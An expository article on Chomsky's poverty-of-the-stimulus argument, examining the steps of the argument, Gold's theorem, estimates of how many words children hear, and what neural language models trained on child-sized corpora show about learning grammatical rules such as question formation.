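# The Poverty of the Stimulus and Neural Language Learners: Chomsky's Argument from the Quantity and Quality of Children's Input

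## Grammar, inductive bias and language models: the basic concepts

The poverty of the stimulus is the claim that children hear too little language, and too little of the right kind, to account for the grammar they acquire. The linguist Noam Chomsky used it to argue that children have an innate bias that helps them learn language. For decades the evidence came from linguists' analyses of adult grammar and from studies of children. Researchers can now also train a neural network on roughly as much language as a child hears and see which grammatical rules it learns. The debate's terms come from both linguistics and machine learning.

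### What speakers know

In linguistics, knowing a grammar means being able to tell which strings of words belong to one's language and how their parts fit together. Hardly anyone learns this from a teacher, and most speakers cannot state the rules they follow. For example, English speakers asked for the plural of the made-up noun "wug" will end it with a z sound, as in "dogs", but they will end the plural of "wup" with an s sound, as in "cups". Few could explain that the ending depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate in the sound before it.

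The same knowledge extends to sentences nobody has met before. Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is nonsense and was surely new at the time, yet English speakers hear it as grammatical, unlike "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Linguists call this knowledge competence and distinguish it from performance, which is what people actually say, including slips and false starts. They mark ungrammatical sentences with an asterisk.

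### Structural rules and linear rules

The words of a sentence group into phrases, and phrases sit inside larger phrases. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the phrase "the cabinet" sits inside "to the cabinet", which sits inside "the keys to the cabinet". Brackets make the nesting visible:

[The keys [to [the cabinet]]] [are [on [the table]]]

The pronoun "they" can replace the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet", giving "They are on the table". No single word can replace "cabinet are", because those two words are adjacent but don't form a phrase. Phrases can be nested inside one another with no fixed limit, so a speaker can extend this one to "the keys to the cabinet in the office on the second floor" and continue from there.

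In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys", the main noun of the subject, is plural. The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb but does not affect it. "The verb agrees with the main noun of its subject" is a structural rule, defined by how phrases are nested. "The verb agrees with the nearest noun before it" is a linear rule, defined by the order of words. Both rules give the same result for "The keys are on the table", so a learner who had heard only short sentences like that one could not tell them apart.

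Yes/no questions are the most debated case. English forms them by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is" or "will", to the front. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through the example with a short statement and a longer one:

| Statement | Structural rule: move the main clause's auxiliary | Linear rule: move the first auxiliary |
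|---|---|---|
| The man is tall. | Is the man tall? | Is the man tall? |
| The man who is tall is in the room. | Is the man who is tall in the room? | \*Is the man who tall is in the room? |

The short statement contains one auxiliary, so both rules produce the same question. The longer one contains two, and the first is in the clause "who is tall", inside the subject. The question "Is the man who is tall in the room?" therefore distinguishes the rules, because only the correct one allows it.

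### Inductive bias

Two rules that agree on everything a learner has met, and disagree afterwards, are nothing peculiar to language. Take the number series 2, 4, 8. One rule doubles each number and continues with 16. Another adds 2, then 4, then 6, and continues with 14. In fact any number at all can come next. The formula

2ⁿ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3 whatever the value of c, because the part with c in it vanishes at each of those points. Its fourth term is 16 + 6c. Learning that the fourth number is 16 forces c to be zero, but then someone can write a new formula with the extra factor (n − 4), and the trouble moves on to the fifth number.

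Most people still say 16. The data fit the other rules equally well, so the preference for doubling comes from the people themselves. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate it in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* with a made-up word. Someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner who generalizes by shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", and one who generalizes by colour will conclude that it means "blue object".

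A learner without any bias would have to treat every continuation of 2, 4, 8 as equally good, so it could store the three numbers but never predict a fourth. Every learner that goes beyond its data, whether a child or a computer program, therefore has some bias. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice or error.

Biases differ in strength. A hard bias excludes some rules entirely. For example, a program that can represent only doubling will never learn to continue 2, 4, 8 with 14, however often it sees that sequence. A soft bias only ranks the rules, and enough evidence can overturn the ranking. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that large neural networks learn mostly under soft biases, and that what a network can represent in principle matters less than which of the available rules it favours.

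### Nativism and empiricism

Every learner has some bias, so the dispute about children is over which kind they have. A language-specific bias applies only to language. An example would be an expectation that rules will refer to main clauses and auxiliaries, since those notions are no use for seeing or counting. A general-purpose bias, such as a preference for short rules, applies to any data, including number series and tunes as well as sentences. Nativism is the view that acquiring a grammar takes innate language-specific bias, and empiricism is the view that general-purpose learning from rich input is enough.

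Empiricists can accept that some capacities are innate, and Dupre notes that the debate has long since moved past the "blank slate". The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose empiricist account is among the most developed, credits children with innate capacities for recognizing patterns, paying attention, working out what other people are thinking and collaborating, none of which is dedicated to language. Evidence that children have an innate bias therefore favours nativism only if the bias is specific to language, which can be hard to establish. A preference for nested structure, for example, would be language-specific if it applied only to sentences, but general-purpose if people also used it to organize other things, such as a plan with steps inside steps.

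### How a language model works

A language model is a system trained to predict words from their context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook. A reasonable model gives "blue" a fair probability as the next word and "refrigerator" a tiny one. Because the model does this at every position, it also gives a probability to a whole sentence, which is the probability of the first word times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

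Such products quickly become minute, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, since 8 is 2³. A word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word the model treats as certain has none. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so less expected words have higher surprisal. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

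The simplest language models, called n-gram models, predict each word from the n − 1 words before it, using the frequencies of word sequences in a body of text. Jurafsky and Martin build one from pairs of words in 9,332 queries to an early restaurant-information system. Their model gives "I want English food" a probability of 0.000031, or about 15 bits. Nearly 10 of those bits come from "English", which seldom followed "want" in the queries. The weakness of n-gram models is that they can't use words further back. In the sentence about the keys, a model that looks two words back must choose between "is" and "are" based on "the cabinet", because "keys" comes too early for it to use.

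A neural network calculates its predictions through a long series of arithmetic operations instead of storing a table of counts. The result depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how training sets them. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, such as "the keys to the cabinet", and the network returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program compares these probabilities with the word that came next, "are", and computes an error, usually the surprisal of that word. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next stretch of text. The predictions improve over many repetitions.

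Nobody tells the network which sentences are grammatical or gives it any rules. What it learns depends on the text and on its own inductive bias, which comes from the network's design, the procedure for adjusting its weights, and even its random starting weights. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of their networks, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Some copies of the same design generalized quite differently from others, so a result from a single trained network is weak evidence about its design.

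Two designs have dominated the field. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time and after each word updates a list of numbers that summarizes the sentence so far. Components called gates control how much of the old summary the network keeps. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes how much weight to give each preceding word when making a prediction, so "keys" can strongly influence the prediction of "are" however many words separate them.

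Futrell and Mahowald object to critics who treat neural language models as larger n-gram models. They argue that a network trained on strings of words is not limited to learning facts about strings, just as children who learn from a stream of sound are not limited to learning patterns of sound. They also class neural language models as general-purpose learners, because the models' biases do not limit them to learning language.

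### Scoring a minimal pair

Asking a network outright whether a sentence is grammatical is a poor test of what it has learned. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical": it would have the same knowledge of sentence structure and be unable to answer. A network trained on a few million words of talk to children is close to that position. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which one is grammatical and the other is not, and compare the probabilities:

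The keys to the cabinet are on the table.

\*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The two sentences are identical up to the verb. If a network gives "are" a probability of 1/8 at that point and "is" a probability of 1/32, their surprisals are 3 bits and 5 bits. If "on the table" is about equally expected after either verb, the grammatical sentence has the lower total by about 2 bits, and the network passes this pair. The score on a test is the percentage of pairs passed, and guessing gives 50 percent on average.

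Comparing the probabilities of a single word is sometimes enough, but often it is not. "No students have ever lived here" and "\*Most students have ever lived here" differ in their first word, but the second becomes ungrammatical only at "ever". *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) therefore compares the probabilities of the two complete sentences.

Millière describes a 2016 test of subject-verb agreement in which Linzen and colleagues fed sentences from Wikipedia word by word to an LSTM and compared its predictions for the singular and plural forms of the verb. With four misleading nouns between subject and verb, the network did much worse than chance, as one would expect if it were matching the verb to nearby nouns. A later test of BERT, a transformer, found almost no errors, even with several misleading nouns in between.

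A model's score should be compared with human scores rather than with a perfect score, because people don't always choose the expected answer. On BLiMP, a widely used collection of 67 types of minimal pair with 1,000 pairs of each, individual human judgments match the expected answer about 89 percent of the time. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, scored 81.5 percent.

The two sentences of a pair must also express the same message, because a sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to want to express that message as well as on its grammar. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "\*The moon emerge", because people mostly write about one moon. The faulty sentence should instead be paired with "The moon emerges", which expresses the same message, so that the difference in probability reflects the error.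 The same reasoning led them to predict that no probability cut-off would cleanly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when each is considered on its own. Their results on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this prediction, though some linguists take the lack of a cut-off as a reason to distrust probability as a guide to grammar at all.

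## Chomsky's argument, premise by premise

Chomsky had published the main parts of the argument by 1965, settled on its standard example over the next decade, and named it in 1980. During that time he changed how he described the faults in children's input, and the different faults support different steps of the argument.

### How the argument took shape

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky remarked only in passing that people's experience of their language is finite and accidental. In 1962 he still described a child's input as "a sufficiently large and representative set of utterances". Thomas (2002), in *Development of the concept of "the poverty of the stimulus"*, points out that this description assumes a rather rich contribution from the environment.

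By *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky had become much less generous about children's input. The first chapter lists several facts that a theory of acquisition has to account for. The grammar a child acquires is, in his view, a deep and abstract theory. The available data are of "degenerate quality and narrowly limited extent", where "degenerate" means full of fragments and faulty expressions. The grammars children end up with are also strikingly uniform, and they vary little with intelligence, motivation or emotional state. Given these facts, Chomsky saw little hope that much of the structure of a language could be learned by an organism "initially uninformed as to its general character". He still tentatively assumed that children learn from corrections which strings are not sentences. Linguists in the generative school that grew from his work later rejected that assumption,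 which made the input look poorer still.

Chomsky introduced the example of the two question rules in the late 1960s and used it again in *Problems of Knowledge and Freedom* (1971), but later writers usually cite the version in *Reflections on Language* (1975). Puckica (2017), in *Poverty of the stimulus and yes-no interrogatives in English*, quotes the main passages. Chomsky called the linear rule "extremely simple" and the structural rule "far more complex". He said that children never produce questions like "\*Is the man who tall is in the room?", although a person might live for years without hearing a sentence that shows the linear rule is wrong. He inferred that children are born with a principle of structure dependence, an instruction to consider only structural rules. He wrote that this principle "is not learned, but forms part of the conditions for language learning".

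The phrase "poverty of the stimulus" first appeared in *Rules and Representations* (1980), where Chomsky presented the argument as a variant of a classical one and cited Socrates and Descartes. According to Thomas, he distinguished that same year between the degeneracy of the stimulus, meaning the errors in it, and its poverty, meaning its lack of evidence for things that speakers come to know, such as which strings are ungrammatical. Chomsky held that poverty was the essential obstacle to learning from input, so his argument no longer depended on the "degenerate quality" he had cited in 1965.

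### The steps

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, state the argument in terms of a set of competing hypotheses. With each assumption on a line of its own, it runs as follows:

1. A child learning a grammar chooses from a set of possible rules, H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}, in which h₀ is the rule that adult speakers follow.
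2. The child hears a finite sample of the language, D.
3. Several rules in H fit D equally well.
4. Children nevertheless all arrive at h₀.
5. Something other than D must therefore make children prefer h₀, and that is an inductive bias.
6. The bias is innate and specific to language.

Much of this is already in *Aspects*. Chomsky listed there what a child must have to learn a language, including a limited class of possible grammars and a method for choosing among those that fit the data. In machine learning terms, the limited class is a hard bias and the method for choosing is a soft one. He thought children needed this method because every serious theory of grammar allowed mutually inconsistent grammars that fit the same data.

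The claim about the quantity of input supports step 2, and the claim about its quality supports step 3. Suppose that a fraction p of the sentences children hear are decisive, and that a child hears N sentences. The child will then hear pN decisive sentences on average. If they turn up at random, the chance of hearing none at all is about

e^(−pN)

If one sentence in a million is decisive, a child who hears one million sentences has a 37 percent chance of hearing no decisive ones, and a child who hears three million has a 5 percent chance. Doubling the amount of speech helps as much as doubling the share of decisive sentences. But if that share is zero, no amount of speech helps, because questions like "Is the man tall?" fit both rules.

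Step 4 concerns all children, so an empiricist cannot rely on how much evidence children hear on average. Dupre notes that the argument succeeds if even one child learns the rule without adequate evidence. An empiricist therefore has to show that the evidence reaches every child who learns the rule, and that children can take it in.

### Two rules and the odds

Errors in the input affect step 3 as well, because a child who knows that people make mistakes could dismiss a decisive sentence as one of them. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much this matters. Take a learner who is considering only the two question rules and who starts out thinking the linear rule ten times as likely as the structural one, in keeping with Chomsky's view that the linear rule is simpler. Each sentence changes the odds as follows:

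new odds = old odds × P(sentence | linear rule) / P(sentence | structural rule)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is 1 for "Is the man tall?", which is equally probable under both rules. Speakers who followed the linear rule would produce "Is the man who is tall in the room?" only by mistake. If they did so one hundredth as often as speakers who followed the structural rule, a noise rate of 1 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 1/100.

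| Sentences heard | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds, linear to structural |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 like "Is the man tall?" | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| The same 1,000 and one decisive sentence | 1/100 | 1 to 10 |
| The same 1,000 and two decisive sentences | 1/10,000 | 1 to 1,000 |

A single decisive sentence reverses the learner's preference, while a thousand ambiguous ones leave it unchanged. With a noise rate of 20 percent, one decisive sentence would leave the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the linear rule, and the learner would need a second to prefer the other rule. Errors thus raise the number of decisive sentences a learner needs, but they don't make that rule unlearnable.

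If the child hears no decisive sentences, the final odds equal the starting odds. If all children still choose the structural rule, they must have favoured it from the start. This is the reasoning from step 3 to step 5, expressed as odds. Pearl (2021) likewise defines the poverty of the stimulus as ambiguity that the data cannot resolve.

The result is sensitive to two assumptions. One is that the likelihood ratio of ordinary sentences is exactly 1. If it were 0.99, a thousand of them would turn odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the linear rule into odds of about 2,300 to 1 against it. Indirect evidence could work this way. Puckica observes, for example, that "\*Is the boy who smiling is happy?" contains the sequence "who smiling", and that English relative clauses of this kind always have a finite verb after "who". A learner who had picked that up from ordinary statements would have a reason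 to avoid the faulty question without hearing the correct one.

The other assumption is the starting odds of 10 to 1. These rest on the claim that the linear rule is simpler, but in *Aspects* Chomsky had denied that there is any known absolute sense of simplicity for comparing theories of grammar. The linear rule is short for a learner whose basic notions are words and their positions. For a learner who already groups words into phrases, the structural rule, "move the auxiliary that follows the subject", is about as short, so the starting odds might be even or favour that rule.

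### From a bias to a language-specific bias

Step 5 follows from the earlier steps, but it would hold for any learner that goes beyond its data, whatever it is learning. Dupre therefore treats the claim that the bias is specific to language as a separate premise that needs its own support. The claim that the bias is innate also needs support, because a four-year-old who favours structural rules for questions may have learned that preference from other sentences heard earlier. Chomsky allowed for something like this in a note to *Aspects*, where he granted that the child's initial equipment might itself develop from deeper innate structure in ways that depend partly on the data.

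Chomsky argued for the further premise. In the 1975 example, as Dupre explains, a learner needs only a general sense of order to find the first auxiliary in a string, but "main auxiliary" is a grammatical notion. The inference holds only if children cannot build such notions from what they hear. If a general-purpose learner can discover from ordinary statements that words form phrases, it can state the structural rule without being born with the vocabulary for it.

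Chomsky also argues in *Aspects* from rules that no language uses. Some would be easy to describe, such as forming questions by reversing the order of all the words, swapping the odd-numbered words with the even-numbered ones, or putting a marker in the middle of the sentence. Chomsky predicted that people might master such a system as a puzzle but would not acquire it as they acquire a language, because the mind's capacity for language excludes it. This is better evidence for step 6, since a learner with no preference for structure has no obvious reason to avoid these rules. But a general preference for nested groups would exclude them just as well, so the prediction could come true even if the bias is not specific to language.

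### Unlearnable from any data, or from a child's data

In *Aspects*, Chomsky separated two questions that later discussions often confuse. "Adequacy-in-principle" concerns whether a learning method could arrive at the right kind of grammar at all, and "feasibility" concerns whether it could do so "within the given constraints of time and access". He thought the empiricist proposals of the 1960s failed so clearly in principle that hardly anyone had needed to ask about feasibility. The methods he had in mind divided utterances into segments and sorted the segments into classes. Neural networks learn differently, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to them.

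The strong claim is that no amount of input would be enough for a learner without innate knowledge of grammar. Puckica reports that Howard Lasnik and Juan Uriagereka defended it for question formation in 2002. They argued that even after hearing a decisive sentence, a child could adopt some other wrong rule that allows it, such as "Move the last auxiliary", which correctly turns "The man who is tall is in the room" into "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Puckica replies that ordinary questions such as "Are you saying that she won't come?" refute that rule, because "won't" is the last auxiliary but does not move. Some other rule will always fit the evidence so far, as with the number series, so this version of the strong claim shows only that learners need some bias and gives no special reason to posit knowledge of grammar.

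The weak claim is that the input children get is not enough, whether or not a learner could succeed with more. Legate and Yang (2002) take this position in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*. They accept that children's input includes sentences that refute the linear rule but argue that it includes too few. They judge how many a child needs by comparison with another part of English grammar that children master at about the same age. The weak claim has more content because it depends on facts about children and could turn out to be false. It also fits Chomsky's wording in 1975, when he said that people might not encounter the relevant sentences, not that such sentences would be useless to them.

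### What Gold's theorem proves

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper "Language identification in the limit" provides the best-known mathematical support for the strong claim. Gold imagined a learner who receives an endless stream of sentences from some language. The stream contains no errors and eventually includes every sentence of the language. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if at some point the guess is right and never changes again.

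Gold proved that no learner can succeed in this way on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Suppose a learner can identify every finite language, and take an infinite language with sentences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Someone repeats s₁ until the learner guesses the language {s₁}, which it must eventually do because {s₁} is finite. The stream then mixes in s₂ until the learner guesses {s₁, s₂}, then s₃, and so on forever. Every sentence of the infinite language appears in the stream, yet the learner never stops changing its guess. Learners can succeed on far larger classes if the stream also includes ungrammatical strings labelled as such. Since children get few corrections, many writers concluded that Gold had shown grammar to be unlearnable without innate knowledge.

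Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, say that this "grossly overstates what Gold shows". One reason is that the theorem applies only to learners who must be prepared to learn any finite language as well as an infinite one. No child faces that task, and the result need not apply to a learner who excludes some of those languages or prefers some to others. The theorem thus supports step 5, but it doesn't show whether the bias is specific to language.

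The proof also depends on a stream of sentences arranged to mislead the learner, in which each new sentence is withheld until the learner has guessed wrong. Ordinary speakers produce sentences with fairly stable frequencies, so a learner can draw conclusions from what never turns up. Dupre lists a third question rule, which lets any auxiliary move to the front. It allows both "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and the faulty version, so no grammatical sentence can strictly refute it. But if speakers who followed this rule used the two versions equally often, each correct question would be half as probable as under the structural rule. Ten correct questions and no faulty ones would then shift the odds against the third rule by a factor of 1,024. James Horning used the same principle in 1969 to prove that a learner can identify a broad family of grammars with nested phrases from randomly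 drawn grammatical sentences alone.

Gold's and Horning's results both allow the learner unlimited time. Gold's learner fails even with endless data, and Horning's succeeds only in the long run, so neither result shows whether a child can learn a particular rule from five years of speech.

### Pullum and Scholz's reconstruction

Pullum and Scholz complained that hardly anyone who cited the argument had stated it. They counted thirteen different claims that authors combined in varying mixtures, among them that children learn fast, that nobody rewards them for it, and that the speech they hear contains errors. From this mixture they picked out what they considered the strongest argument and put it in deductive form:

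a. Children learn their first language either from data, by the methods they also use to learn other things, or with the help of inborn information about language.

b. If they learn from data alone, they can never learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence.

c. They do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.

d. So they do not learn from data alone.

e. So they learn with the help of inborn information about language.

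The reasoning is valid, and Pullum and Scholz accepted premise (a) for the sake of argument, while allowing that it might be a false dichotomy. That left premise (c) to test. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson had objected that such a premise undermines itself, because a linguist who says there is no evidence for some fact about English must have discovered that fact somehow. If the linguist found it from evidence, then evidence exists, and if the linguist knew it innately, the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Pullum and Scholz answered by weakening the premise to say that the evidence exists and a linguist can find it by searching intensively, but it is so rare that not every child comes across it.

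They wrote that a nativist has to complete five tasks to establish premise (c) for any piece of grammar. The table applies these tasks to the question rule.

| Task | For the question rule | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Describe exactly what children come to know | Questions front the main clause's auxiliary | Descriptive linguistics |
| Specify the sentences that would count as crucial evidence | "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and others like it | Formal language theory |
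| Show that nobody could learn the rule from data without them | No other sentences would do | Learnability theory |
| Show that children do not hear them | They are missing, or nearly so, from speech to children | Study of recorded speech |
| Show that children do acquire the knowledge | Children reliably ask such questions correctly | Developmental psychology |

The third task is the hardest, and premise (b) depends on it. A learner who prefers structural rules for general reasons would not need to hear even one decisive question. Evidence can therefore be called crucial only relative to a specified general-purpose learner, and authors who argued from the rarity of a sentence type usually took that learner for granted. Experiments with neural networks bear most directly on this task, because researchers can remove the supposedly crucial sentences from the training text and see whether a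 network still learns the rule.

Pullum and Scholz examined four cases that linguists had worked out in some detail, and judged that all four failed. One came from an experiment by Peter Gordon (1986), in which children aged three to six readily made up compounds such as "mice-eater" but avoided "rats-eater". Gordon concluded that they knew a rule allowing irregular but not regular plurals as the first part of a compound. They could hardly have learned it from examples, since a million words of English text contained only three compounds with the irregular plurals Gordon looked for, against 153 with the singular forms of the same nouns. But adults often use regular plurals in that position, in words like "chemicals-maker" and "securities-dealer". The case failed at the first task because the rule Gordon credited to the children is not a rule of English.

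## How much language a child hears

Chomsky called the data available to children "narrowly limited" but gave no figure. Later estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million, and the difference matters most for rare sentences. If a type of sentence turns up about once in every 10 million words, a child who hears 6 million words has a 55 percent chance of never hearing it, compared with about one chance in 400 for a child who hears 60 million.

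### How researchers made the estimates

Nobody has transcribed everything a child hears over five years, so researchers extrapolate from samples. For the best-known sample, Betty Hart and Todd Risley observed 42 American families for an hour a month until the child turned three. Hart and Risley (2003) report in *The Early Catastrophe* that children heard an average of 2,153 words an hour in professional families, 1,251 in working-class families and 616 in families on welfare. Assuming a 14-hour waking day, they calculated totals of 11.2, 6.5 and 3.2 million words a year. They projected totals only to age four. Adding a fifth year at the same rates gives 16 to 56 million words, which Yang and colleagues round to 15 to 55 million.

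These totals are extrapolated from thirty hours of recording to about 13,000 waking hours. The visits were usually in the early evening, when families talk more than at other times, and some parents may have talked more because a visitor was listening. Both effects would make the totals too high.

Instead of sending a visitor to the home, Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) had each child carry a recorder in a pocket all day. They used LENA (Language Environment Analysis), a system whose software estimates word counts without a transcript, and collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings from 329 families in the Denver area. The children heard about 12,300 adult words a day, or roughly 4.5 million a year. *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (Dupre, 2026) gives the range across families as 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 10 to 35 million over five years.

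LENA's figure is about 1,000 words an hour, below the average for Hart and Risley's working-class families, even though LENA counts any adult speech near the child and Hart and Risley described their totals as words addressed to children. Hart and Risley's evening visits probably explain part of the difference.

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, took a million words a month as a rough ceiling and 100,000 a month as a floor for children who hear little speech. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, combined Hart and Risley's data with later recordings by Douglas Sperry and colleagues and calculated an average of 1,537 words an hour addressed to the child, or 561,000 a month.

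| Estimate | Method | Words a year | Words by age five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Risley | Observed hours, scaled to a 14-hour day | 3.2–11.2 million | 16–56 million |
| Gilkerson and colleagues | Software counts from 12-hour recordings | 2–7 million | 10–35 million |
| Frank, 2023 | Outer bounds from earlier studies | 1.2–12 million | 6–60 million |
| Frank, 2026 | Average hourly rate, scaled to a 12-hour day | 6.7 million | 34 million |

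Using Hart and Risley's 14-hour day instead of a 12-hour one would raise the last total to 39 million. Recording a child almost continuously, as the First 1,000 Days project set out to do, avoids most of this extrapolation.

### Income, overheard speech and automatic counting

Later recordings show a weaker link between family income and how much speech a child hears than Hart and Risley's figures do. According to NPR (2018), Sperry and colleagues analyzed recordings from five poor and working-class communities. The poorest children in South Baltimore heard 1.7 times as many words an hour as Hart and Risley's welfare group. Poor children in rural Alabama heard three times as many, or about 1,850 an hour, well above Hart and Risley's working-class average. Gilkerson and colleagues found that children whose mothers had finished college heard about 24 percent more adult words a day than other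 children. That makes a gap of about 4 million words by age four, compared with 30 million in Hart and Risley's data. In *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, Bergelson and colleagues (2023) used more than 40,000 hours of recordings and found that socioeconomic status did not explain how much adult talk children heard.

An empiricist has to explain how every child learns language, so the low end of the range of input matters more than the average. Hart and Risley noted that all 42 children in their study learned to talk, including those who heard the least speech at home.

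The low end depends heavily on whether overheard speech counts. Among the Tsimane', a people in Bolivia, researchers have estimated that adults and other children speak directly to a young child for as little as half a minute an hour. At an assumed 150 words a minute over a 12-hour day, that is about 1.6 million words by age five, roughly a quarter of Frank's lower bound. These children also overhear other people's conversations, so their total input could be many times larger.

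Siblings have a similar effect in American homes. *The Role of Siblings on Infant Language Exposure in Daylong Audio Recordings* (Galindo and Montag, July 2026) analyzes 76 daylong recordings from 26 families with infants aged 6 to 12 months. Infants with older siblings heard about half as much speech directed at them as infants without, and the drop occurred only while the older sibling was present.

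Researchers have not settled how much children learn from speech meant for someone else. In a 2013 study by Weisleder and Fernald of 29 Spanish-learning toddlers from low-income families, those whom adults spoke to more had larger vocabularies, but overheard speech made no measurable difference. In experiments, though, young children have learned words from conversations they overheard. These results concern vocabulary, and a four-year-old might still learn something about word order from overhearing adults.

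LENA's adult word count cannot show how much speech is directed to the child, because it also includes other speech nearby. Even counting words is difficult for software because, as *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) explains, spoken words run together without clear acoustic boundaries. LENA therefore first sorts the sound into categories such as adult male, adult female, child and television. It then estimates the number of words in the clear adult stretches from their vowels and consonants, leaving out television and overlapping speech.

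LENA's word count averaged only 2 percent below that of human transcribers across 70 hours of English. Its counts for individual recordings are less reliable. *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* cites a check on Mandarin in which LENA's counts correlated with human counts at 0.73, so they accounted for only about half of the variation. Families also talk more on some days than on others. Averaging over hundreds of recordings reduces the effect of counting errors and daily variation, but the highest and lowest counts still include both, so the true range between families is probably somewhat narrower than the published one.

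### Training text in years of childhood

Developers measure training text in tokens, the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a language model reads. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) convert training sets into years of human experience at 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year. That is the rate for Hart and Risley's professional families. It is close to the top of every estimate, so each training set converts to fewer years than it would at a more typical rate. The last column below uses the 4.5 million words a year that Gilkerson and colleagues recorded.

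| Training text | Tokens | Years at 11 million a year | Years at 4.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech to children | 8.6 million | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia sample | 90 million | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 | 1,800 |
| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 | 25,000 |
| A current large model | 20 trillion | 1.8 million | 4.4 million |

The last row uses 20 trillion tokens as an example because Dupre puts the newest models at tens of trillions. The figure for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is uncertain. Frank (2023) gives 500 billion tokens, which would take about 45,000 years to hear at the faster rate.

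All these conversions treat a token as a word, although most models use more than one token per word. The code that Frank posted in 2024 for his comparison uses 0.75 words per token, which reduces GPT-2's 8 billion tokens to 6 billion words and its 730 years to about 545. The ratio depends on the text and on how the software splits it. In Frank's 2026 experiments, 24 million words of family conversation came to about 47 million tokens, or about half a word per token. Models also receive text already split into tokens, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

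At 0.75 words to a token, 20 trillion tokens are 15 trillion words. That is 250,000 times Frank's upper bound for what a child hears by age five, and 2.5 million times the lower bound. In 2023 Frank put the gap between children and large models at four or five orders of magnitude. It is now five or six.

Repeated passes over a small training set complicate the word count more than the definition of a token does. Frank's 2026 networks went through the same 24 million words up to 20 times. At 11 million words a year, that is about two years of childhood input counting the text once, and up to 44 years counting every pass. A test of the quantity premise should count the text once, because the premise concerns the evidence in the input and rereading adds no new sentences. But a comparison of how efficiently children and networks learn has to include the passes, because a child cannot replay a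 year of conversation 20 times.

### What success and failure at large scale imply

If a decisive kind of sentence occurs once in 100 million words, a child who hears 30 million words by age five has a 74 percent chance of hearing none. GPT-2's 6 billion words of training text would contain about 60 such sentences, and a training set of 15 trillion words would contain 150,000. A large network that learns the rule may therefore have learned it from examples that most children miss, so a nativist can accept the network's success without giving up any part of the argument. Dupre likewise calls such models poor evidence against the claim that children need an innate boost.

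If a network learns a rule from more text than a child hears, that result refutes the strong claim that no amount of input would be enough, provided the network started without a bias toward the rule. Testing the weak claim, that a child's input is not enough, requires training a network on about as many words as a child hears, so researchers build training corpora of 10 to 50 million words.

Failure at large scale is stronger evidence, because a network that misses a rule after reading 10,000 years' worth of text has had far more chances to learn it than any child. Lan and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that a good general-purpose learner might not acquire the rule from a child's input either. But the network may instead be unable to represent the rule, or its training method may bias it against rules it could represent. Written text also lacks the tone of voice and surroundings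 that help a child interpret a sentence. On bias, Lan and colleagues reply that engineers have spent years designing these networks to capture patterns in language, so any bias probably favours such rules. Failure is therefore informative about the text, although it does not rule out a defect in the network.

### The efficiency gap in 2026

Frank told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing roughly 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words becomes "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). A network that cannot write sensible sentences may still have learned some grammar. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on only 10 million words scored above chance on grammatical rules central to Chomsky's argument, but improved less efficiently than children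 do as the input grew.

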